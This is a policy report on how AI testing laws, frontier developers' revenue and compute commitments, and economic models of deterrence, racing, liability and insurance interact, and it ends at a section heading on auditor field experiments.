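# Commercial incentives and testing mandates in AI safety regulation

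## What AI testing laws require and how AI developers make money

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models write software, find flaws in computer code and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and attackers can use the same abilities. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites models that have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Since 2024, the European Union and several American states have responded to such risks with testing mandates, which are legal duties to test a model, to submit the model or its developer to an audit, or to report the results, before or after release.

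The companies subject to these testing requirements earn money by releasing models. The central question is whether a duty to test can change a release decision if the reward for releasing early stays the same. A test only produces information, which matters if someone inside the company has a reason to act on it or someone outside has the power to make the company act.

Suppose that in the week before a model's planned launch, a test shows that it gives real help to people breaking into computer networks. The developer could comply in substance by postponing the launch, retraining the model or adding safeguards until the risk falls. It could comply only in form by publishing the report the law requires, describing the result in general terms and launching on schedule, which would leave the risk unchanged. Or it could evade the rule by skipping the test, leaving the result out of the report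 or keeping the model just outside the legal definition. A regulator cannot distinguish the first two responses by counting filed documents.

The company and its managers also have separate interests. The company pays any fine, but managers choose the launch date, and much of their wealth is equity pay (shares or share options), which gains value as the company's market value rises. A manager who sells shares before anyone discovers a violation keeps the gain and leaves the buyer with the loss.

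A company's financial incentive to comply depends on the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability that an authority finds the violation and punishes it. A $1 million fine with a one-in-five chance of being imposed amounts to an expected penalty of $200,000. A company that cared only about money would release early whenever the gain exceeded the expected penalty plus its expected losses from lawsuits and departing customers. Managers have other motives, including fear of the harm itself, but the expected penalty is the incentive that a legislature can set.

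### What the laws require

As of December 2026, several of the main rules define what they cover by training operations, the number of calculations a computer performs to train a model.

| Law or agreement | Who it covers | What it requires | Who picks and pays the auditor | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Providers of such models in the EU; stricter duties above 10^25 training operations | Technical documentation; above the threshold also model evaluations, adversarial tests, risk mitigation and incident reports | No general audit duty; the European Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: August 2, 2025. Fines: August 2, 2026 |
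| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, reports of critical safety incidents | No audit duty | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek a state designation | Proof of expertise and yearly reports from the auditor; audits stay voluntary | The developer that commissions the audit | Loss of the designation | January 1, 2027 |
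| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law | Registration, independence rules, minimum contents for audit reports | The company that commissions the audit | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | Ban on unregistered audits: January 1, 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No audit duty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
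| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | An external auditor, on a voluntary basis | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |

Illinois has also followed California with SB 315, which Ziosi counts with New York's act among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing program. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new session opens on January 3, 2027.

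The state laws follow the pattern of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A large developer must write and publish its own safety framework, stating which catastrophic risks it tests for, what result would count as dangerous and what it will do then. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report on its risk assessments, which developers usually include in a "system card". It must tell the state about critical safety incidents and, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, protect employees who report serious risks. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer publishes nothing, makes false statements or breaks its own framework.

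No official in that sequence decides whether the model is safe enough to sell. The developer, not the state, sets the level a model must meet before release, but the state can hold the developer to it, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise little. A framework containing the sentence "we will not release a model that scores above this threshold" creates an obligation that a prosecutor can enforce, whereas one that commits the developer only to "consider appropriate mitigations" creates almost none. A developer can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

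Ziosi defends this design on the grounds that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Developers also hold much of the technical knowledge. SB 53 therefore lets them choose their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies can check and later laws can draw on. By that standard, the act could succeed without delaying a single release. People who disagree about whether it works often disagree about whether its purpose is to slow releases or to produce evidence.

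The EU AI Act comes closest to restraining developers. It requires providers of models above its threshold to evaluate the model, attack it on purpose to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks, rather than letting developers define all of their own duties. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But providers need no approval before launch, so the Commission uses these powers after release, when customers are already using the model.

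California's two audit laws of September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require developers to be audited. A third-party audit is an examination by a body outside the developer, whoever chooses and pays it. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that under AB 1405 an auditor must turn down work if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. The report must list deficiencies, remedies and the limits of the audit, and describe whether the client followed its own internal safety standards. SB 813 adds an upper tier of auditors, the Independent Verification Organizations, which show the state that they have expertise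 in AI risk. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls this a voluntary framework.

SB 813 gives developers a legal incentive to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq considers the phrase unclear but takes it to suggest that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This could give developers a reason to let outsiders examine their models, but also a reason to want an audit on file regardless of what it finds. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, defended the laws to CBS News by saying that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," though both laws let developers decline an audit.

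The industry split over the bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) records opposition from the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, which feared that California would have its own regime while national and international standards were still being developed. OpenAI supported both measures and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Supporting a law that requires nothing new commits a developer to little. OpenAI's call for a binding national rule commits it to more, though how much depends on details that no one has written yet.

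Governor Gavin Newsom moved almost at once to strengthen the California scheme. His Executive Order N-9-26 of September 18 brought the opening of the auditor registry forward to 2027 and gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to submit recommendations on stronger measures. These include stationing verification organizations inside frontier developers, independent checks of safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports that cover loss of control over a model, and a government-verified "kill switch." An on-site auditor could learn of a bad test result before launch, while a delay is still possible. The measures are still under study and do not yet bind developers.

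The White House Accord has the widest reach among American developers but the least force. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). An opinion essay in Common Dreams dismisses the Accord as voluntary and nonbinding, which is legally correct. A company that broke it would face only embarrassment. That may matter to firms that sell to governments and banks, but no one can compute an expected penalty from it.

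### Revenue and the price of a delay

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view of how AI developers make money. In November 2026 it became the first standalone frontier developer to sell shares to the public, and American law required it to publish a prospectus. OpenAI filed confidentially and then, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports, postponed its listing to 2027. Google, Microsoft and Meta have had public shareholders for years but can pay for AI out of other businesses. Anthropic's accounts are therefore a fair guide to a company that depends on its models for income, but a poorer guide to Google.

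Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it reached $33.24 billion. By the end of October the company put its run-rate revenue at about $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, according to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*, which cites the amended filing. Run-rate revenue is a projection that assumes customers will go on using the models at the current rate. It is calculated as usage fees over the past 28 days times 13, plus monthly subscription fees times 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

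Roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has tried to move these customers to multi-year deals with fixed minimums by offering lower prices. Until it succeeds, a rival with a better model can take its revenue within weeks.

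Each sale is also very profitable once the model exists. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of running the model for customers, or 66 cents after marketing and reseller fees. Most of the computing bill goes to training, research and internal use. A developer in this position spends most of its money before launch and brings in revenue afterwards, so delaying the launch saves it little money.

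Delaying a new model's release would cost the developer less than that model's full revenue, because older models would keep selling in the meantime. A crude upper estimate assumes that a month's delay pushes the entire growth path back by a month. If annualized revenue kept rising by $10 billion a month, every later month would then bring in about $830 million less. Most of that growth probably does not depend on any single release, but if only one percent of it did, the developer would still forgo about $8 million a month.

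Fines under the state laws look small compared with this. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $128,000 a minute. The $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53 equals less than eight minutes of that revenue, and New York's $3 million for a later violation equals about 23 minutes. A developer would hardly choose a launch date because of the statutory fine alone. But a prosecutor can charge several violations together, and a developer caught breaking its own framework would also face lawsuits and worried customers.

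The European fine, by contrast, grows with a company's revenue. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue was about $138 million for 2025 and about $1 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the Commission were willing to impose a fine near the maximum, the expected penalty could rival the gain from an early release, even with a modest chance of detection.

### Shares in the hands of staff

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and the first trade the next day was at $111.50. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the company at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price based on outstanding shares, or about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes employees' stock options and restricted shares. A holding worth $1 million at the offer price was worth $1.34 million at the first trade.

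Share-based pay also affects how Anthropic presents its results. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the nine months to September and an adjusted operating profit of $4.08 billion, which excludes share-based pay and other items.

Lock-up agreements with the banks restrict when insiders may sell. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days, and the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5 percent must wait up to 365 days. About 3.6 billion shares are exempt, and employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. National Law Review counted some 23 dates or events that release further shares. Staff will therefore sell in stages over the coming year, while the company presumably launches several models, and they have a personal financial interest in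 the share price each time they can sell. Research on executive pay bears on whether that interest weakens compliance.

Anthropic has built unusual defenses against pressure from outside shareholders. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and against a stated public purpose. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders together control 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

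These arrangements weaken one argument in the Common Dreams essay, which warns that quarterly guidance to public shareholders will work against any pause. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, but they can sell, and a falling price would cost every employee who holds shares. The voting structure lets the leadership accept that loss but does not reduce it.

### Computing contracts

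The largest obligations are to suppliers. Anthropic rents most of its computing power and must book it long before it knows how much its customers will use. It disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in its November 10 filing, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year ending September 30, 2027, and much of the rest extends as far as 2045.

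According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported a lower total of at least $518 billion over a decade, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus. About 80 percent of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The draft was earlier and used a different basis for the total.

Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) breaks down the larger sum, the $895.4 billion total in the filing of November 2. About $213.8 billion of it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, and the remaining $680 billion or so is not. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, Amazon $110 billion by April 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can cancel only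 if the supplier commits a serious breach. From March 2027, however, Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that to meet these commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." The Common Dreams essay concludes that the contracts create a powerful incentive against any pause, including one that the company's own safety researchers might recommend. It asks regulators to find out whether the contracts would allow a safety pause without penalty. The terms that Infobae reports for the three big cloud contracts suggest that Anthropic would still owe payments if it paused.

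That argument is strong for a long halt but weak for a short one. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share offering and a private sale to business partners brought in roughly another $105 billion. Together that is more than three times what falls due in the following year. A delay of some weeks need not leave rented computers idle either, because capacity that the postponed model does not need could serve customers of existing models. Anthropic runs its capacity as one pool for training, research and customers, and it says that demand exceeds what it has. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of extra computing at short notice, at prices well above those of its long-term contracts.

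The company risks losing those customers to a competitor while its payments continue. Infobae puts the commitments due before the end of 2030 at about $447.5 billion, far more than the cash in hand. The risk would be much smaller if every frontier developer observed a safety delay than if one company delayed alone.

Some of the financing carries penalties for slow growth. *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (UA.News, 2026), citing Fortune, describes a March 2026 deal that lets Anthropic cover lease payments by issuing the chip designer Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses the deal's revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent, and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85 percent of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate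 would cost an extra $1.68 billion a year, while the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

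## What economic models predict when firms profit from speed

The economist Gary Becker set out the comparison between the expected penalty and the gain from a violation in a 1968 article on crime and punishment. In symbols, a firm that cares only about money obeys a rule if

p × F ≥ g

where p is the probability of punishment, F the penalty and g the gain. A legislature can raise the expected penalty, p × F, with larger fines or more inspections, and the formula treats the two as interchangeable: a $10 million fine with a 10 percent chance of punishment deters as well as a $1 million fine that always follows. Since inspections cost the state money and fines bring it in, this reasoning favors large fines and few inspections. That advice fails once the fine exceeds what the firm owns.

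### A four-week test in numbers

Suppose a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue is legally required to test each model for four weeks before release, but skips the test and launches four weeks early. It normally earns $5 billion in four weeks, and the new model adds 2 percent to that, so g, the gain from launching early, is about $100 million.

A $1 million fine cannot deter this developer at any p, because even certain punishment costs it only one percent of the gain. A prosecutor would have to charge 100 separate violations and win every one. A fine of 3 percent of turnover, the European maximum, would be $1.95 billion, and it deters the developer once p exceeds about 5 percent. That threshold is very sensitive to the assumed gain:

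| Assumed effect of launching four weeks early | Gain (g) | p needed with a $1 million fine | p needed with a $1.95 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% more revenue for four weeks | $100 million | No p is high enough | 5% |
| 10% more revenue for four weeks | $500 million | No p is high enough | 26% |
| 2% more revenue for a year | $1.3 billion | No p is high enough | 67% |
| 10% more revenue for a year | $6.5 billion | No p is high enough | No p is high enough |

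The lower rows represent lasting market share, which the basic example leaves out. The example also counts revenue, but the true gain is profit, which is smaller, plus the saved expense of the test. Lawsuits and departing customers would add to the cost of the violation. The European Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model, which would remove part of g. The violation is also more attractive because the revenue arrives in the first month and the fine perhaps years later. The developer can lower p by hiding what it did. The formula also ignores the separate interests of managers.

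### Races to be first

Becker's rule takes g as given, but the gain from an early release depends on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that dependence, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

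If a team builds a working AI, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain, εse/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/n. This happens at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

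With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams produce one 80 percent of the time. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. The two-team risk at μ = 1 and full enmity then rises from 50 to 67 percent. This complicates the case for disclosure laws, because rivals can learn from a system card how capable a model is. But they can also learn something about how carefully the developer tested, which the economic model doesn't include.

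Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner in a large field is seldom weak. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a disaster risk of about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. When capability matters less, extra teams raise the risk in this case too.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, if the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and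 is more likely to be catastrophic.

Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but below that critical number it can also lower the risk, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore help in an industry with many firms but do harm in one with few.

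In this model, a firm that can credibly commit to going slower induces its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. That suggests an industry-wide testing mandate would do more than add a penalty, because if rivals wait four weeks, each developer has less to fear from waiting and may gain less by cheating. Some gain remains, so the mandate would still need enforcement. The result also gives developers that spend billions on going faster a reason, besides public spirit, to ask for regulation.

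Both models assume that being first is enormously valuable. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the first AI is transformative and the losers get nothing from the market. Today several developers sell competing models at once, and a company that launches a month late loses some customers but stays in business. The race models therefore probably exaggerate the pressure on an ordinary product release. They fit better if a developer believes that a small lead will compound, for instance because its best model speeds up work on the next one.

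### Standards for developers and for the firms that build on them

Race models are little help in deciding where in the industry a rule should apply. Many products pass through two companies, a developer that trains a general model and a specialist that adapts it for, say, medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, examines what happens if the law sets a minimum level of safety for one company or both.

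In the simplest version of the economic model, a developer and a specialist first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then brings the AI model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Revenue equals the final level of safety, so customers pay for safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

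With an equal split and no rule, each company adds 0.25 to safety, for a final level of 0.5. Adding more would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue. The other rows below follow from the same formulas.

| Minimum safety level in law | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
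| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second row, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety and leaves the specialist to do all the work for almost no profit. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the law. PYMNTS's article on the study, *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, gives third-party safety audits as an example of what a developer might cut.

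Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer takes a larger share. When they added performance as a second quality and solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer, weak rules on the specialist also backfired. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in the simple version, though a very high one can drive the companies out of the market.

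The third row shows why both companies might welcome a stricter law. Each earns more than it did without one, and safety doubles. They need the law to enforce this result because a promise alone would not be enough. Once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist would earn the most by stopping at 0.75, which would raise its own profit to about 0.31 and cut the developer's to about 0.13.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the developer, so they do not create the situation in the second row. A law that regulated only hospitals or banks using AI would come closer.

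Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzed a similar supply chain and found no backfiring. In the model, one developer sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency bears the cost. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. The developer's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

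Tsoy's first proposition on regulation is that a minimum standard for the agencies' finished products changes nothing if it is below the level the agencies would choose anyway. If the standard is higher, the agencies make up the difference and the developer invests at least as much as before.

In the second proposition, an audit holds the developer to a minimum contribution to safety. Total safety does not fall, but it may not rise either, because the agencies cut their own spending as the developer contributes more. If the agencies want 100 units of safety in total and the developer supplies 40, the agencies supply the other 60. An audit that forces the developer up to 70 leads the agencies to cut their share to 30, so the total stays at 100. Only a requirement above 100 makes the product safer. A lower requirement can still save money, since the developer does once what each agency would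 otherwise do separately.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their model, which uses a simpler cost function and omits competition and detailed bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In the backfiring model, the companies fix the revenue split before the developer invests, so the developer can cut safety and keep its share. In Tsoy's model, the parties bargain over the access fee after the investment, when a less safe AI model is worth less to the agencies. Commercial contracts take both forms, and the risk of backfiring is probably greatest under long contracts that fix the price in advance.

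Laufer and colleagues also assume strict penalties, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement with sufficiently large fines, so their results describe what happens if firms obey. Both models study a required level of safety. A duty to test works like such a requirement only if a bad result has consequences.

### Tests that unsafe firms would rather not take

A regulator that sees only a model's answers, and not its training or internal workings, may pass an unsafe model by chance or fail a safe one. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, asked whether a regulator could design the terms of a test so that unsafe providers choose not to apply while safe ones still do.

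In this scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a license from a menu. The license determines how much the provider can earn, depending on the test results. The menu works if providers can expect to recover the fee when they meet the standard but not when they break it. Suppose the fee is $10 million and a license lets a provider earn $100 million if its model passes. A provider with an unsafe model and an 8 percent chance of passing expects to earn $8 million, so it stays out. One with a safe model and a 90 percent chance expects to earn $90 million, so it applies. The test can therefore be imperfect, as long as providers know roughly how good their own models are.

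Singh and colleagues also describe a version with penalties, in which the average penalty over all possible test results must exceed a set amount for every provider that breaks the standard. This is close to Becker's rule, except that the randomness of the test replaces the chance of being caught.

Their main theorem is that such a menu exists if and only if the set of result patterns that count as failing is closed and convex, called a credal set. Convex means that any random mixture of two failing patterns also fails. Otherwise a provider could pass by sending each customer's request at random to one of two bad models.

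A checklist can create that loophole. Suppose a rule allows a model to assist with at most 10 percent of dangerous biology requests and at most 10 percent of requests to attack computer networks. One model assists with 2 percent of the biology requests and 16 percent of the network attack requests. Another assists with 16 percent and 2 percent, so both fail. A service that picks between them at random, with equal probability, assists with 9 percent of each and passes, although neither model has become safer.

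A regulator could close the gap by rejecting every mixture of failing models, but it would then also reject an honest developer whose single model scores 9 percent on both. A limit on the average of the two rates avoids this problem, because mixing two models that each exceed the limit cannot produce a service that meets it. However, an average lets a good score in one area make up for a bad one in the other, which few legislators would accept when the areas are biological weapons and network attacks.

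The theorem shows which rules can work in principle. For those rules to work in practice, providers must respond to expected profit, the system tested must be the one customers use, and the right to sell must depend on the test result. Current laws for frontier models do not meet the last condition.

### Effort that goes where the measurement is

Even a test with no loopholes measures only part of what makes a model safe. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in 1991 for workers with several tasks. If an employer can measure only one task and pays for results on it, a worker with limited time shifts effort to that task and neglects the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching good writing. When the neglected task matters enough, the employer can do better by paying a fixed salary than by offering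 a bonus for the measured task.

If hours on either task are equally tiring, but an hour on the measured task earns $50 and an hour on the other earns $20, a worker who cares only about pay spends every hour on the measured task. Raising the bonus for that task to $80 doesn't change this. The worker will spend time on the other task only if the employer raises its reward or lowers the bonus.

A developer's safety staff face a similar choice between tuning a model to refuse the requests in a known test and looking for dangers that no test covers yet. A law that penalizes only failure on the known test makes tuning more valuable to the company. The company may then comply with the law and improve its published score while total risk stays the same or grows.

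How far a testing mandate draws effort away from the search for new dangers depends on whether that search competes with work on known tests. Laufer and colleagues include a similar interaction in the version of their model that covers both performance and safety. When working on both qualities together costs less than working on each separately, a regulated developer invests in both and even exceeds the required level of safety. When doing both is very expensive, the companies specialize, and if only the specialist is regulated, the developer works only on performance. If the same tools serve for known tests and for the search for new dangers, a testing mandate could improve both. If the test mainly rewards memorizing its questions, the mandate will draw staff away from the search.

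Holmström and Milgrom proposed two remedies, weakening rewards for the measured task and putting easily measured and hard-to-measure work in separate jobs. For AI, the second remedy would mean giving the hard-to-measure work to a team, inside or outside the company, whose pay and budget do not depend on published scores. An auditor who chose some tests without notice would also help, because the developer could not predict which work would count.

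### Where the models agree and where one assumption decides

In both supply-chain models, a standard below what firms already do at best leaves safety unchanged, and it can reduce safety if it applies only to the specialist. The models therefore give little reason to expect that laws letting each developer write its own safety framework will improve safety immediately, though such laws may still prevent firms from lowering their standards later.

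The models are also an argument for rules that bind everyone whose effort matters, meaning rivals in the race models and a supplier and its customer in the model by Laufer and colleagues. In both settings, firms can prefer a common rule to none, so a developer's support for a law is only weak evidence that the law is ineffective.

Whether competition makes AI less safe depends on what customers pay for. In the race models, the fastest firm wins the prize, and more rivals usually mean more risk. In Tsoy's model, competition generally pushes the travel agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because accidents cost them money. Both effects can apply to the same product. Bad advice to a customer hurts the seller quickly, but a model that helps a criminal attack a hospital harms people who never bought it, and customers may not notice. Testing mandates for frontier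 models mostly concern the second kind of harm, which Tsoy's analysis leaves out along with all catastrophic risks. The race models are the better guide to that harm, even if they overstate the prize.

The remaining results depend more on the models' assumptions. Whether regulation backfires seems to depend on how the companies bargain, and the danger of information depends on rivals learning about capability without learning about safety. The effect of extra resources reverses depending on the number of firms. None of these results is a sound basis for a law without evidence about the actual market.

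### Liability, insurance and what a firm can pay

A fine punishes a developer for skipping a test, while liability makes the developer pay for any resulting harm, even if no inspector noticed the violation. In theory, a firm that always paid for all the harm it caused would take the right amount of care without a testing mandate, because each precaution would reduce the firm's payments by the amount of harm prevented.

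Adding liability to Becker's rule gives

p × F + q × min(H, W) ≥ g

where q is the extra chance of a disaster for which a court would hold the firm liable, H is the harm, and W is the most the firm can pay. The term min(H, W) means whichever of the two is smaller. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when H is larger than W.

Suppose the invented developer that gains $100 million by skipping its test could pay at most $100 billion, and that skipping the test adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm to the public is $500 million, five times the gain. But the developer's expected payment is only $50 million, because of the limit on what it can pay. Without a fine, skipping the test is profitable, and raising the legal damages to $10 trillion would not change that.

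Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments after its share offering could cover the damage from Katrina but only a small fraction of the cost of the pandemic. Liability can therefore influence a rich developer's decisions about large accidents but still fail to do so for the worst ones. A fine for skipping a test avoids part of this problem because it applies before any disaster and can be set well below the value of the developer's assets.

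Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which an official formula would estimate from measures such as computing power and AI revenue. In the example, the rivals would owe up to $900 billion, an expected cost of $450 million. They would therefore have good reason to find out whether the first developer had run its test, and to press it to do so if it had not. They might also agree on shared safety practices and third-party audits, and Friedman suggests explicitly exempting such agreements from antitrust law.

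A developer might take more risks if its rivals pay part of the damages. Friedman would reduce that danger by making the responsible firm spend all its own money first, but concedes that bankrupting it could put its staff and technology in less careful hands. The scheme also needs courts that hold developers liable. Even the rivals may not have $900 billion, in which case the public would still bear part of the loss.

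Insurers charge for risk before anything goes wrong, so insurance turns a distant loss into a cost in this year's budget. If the law required $500 billion of cover and the insurer knew about the skipped test, the extra 1 in 2,000 risk would add about $250 million to a fair annual premium, which is more than the developer gains by launching early. But if the insurer did not know, the premium would stay the same, and the developer would have less to lose from a disaster than it would without insurance.

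*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines which of these effects is likely to be stronger. Insurers can inspect a company, set conditions, refuse cover and pay for safety research. They have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-checking that protected clients in court without making anyone safer. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, where customers put little pressure on companies to be safe and founders may be overconfident. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the question but did not fund the research.

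Trout does not expect a useful market to form by itself and warns against a broad mandate to buy ordinary insurance. Trout instead proposes a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, with one specialized insurer for the few large developers, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. A mutual would give each developer a stake in how careful the others are, much as Friedman's plan would, and a single insurer would not need to cut its prices to compete for clients. The mandate would also bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. A developer with a captive would pay the premium to its own subsidiary, and no outsider would have a financial stake in whether it ran the test.

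## Field experiments on inspections and paid auditors

The supply-chain models by Laufer and colleagues and by Tsoy assume that the authorities know when a company falls short of a standard. In practice someone has to measure compliance, and the company often chooses and pays that person. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied how this arrangement affects the measurements and whether a different one works better. They ran a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. It covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions.

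### Auditors who depended on the plants

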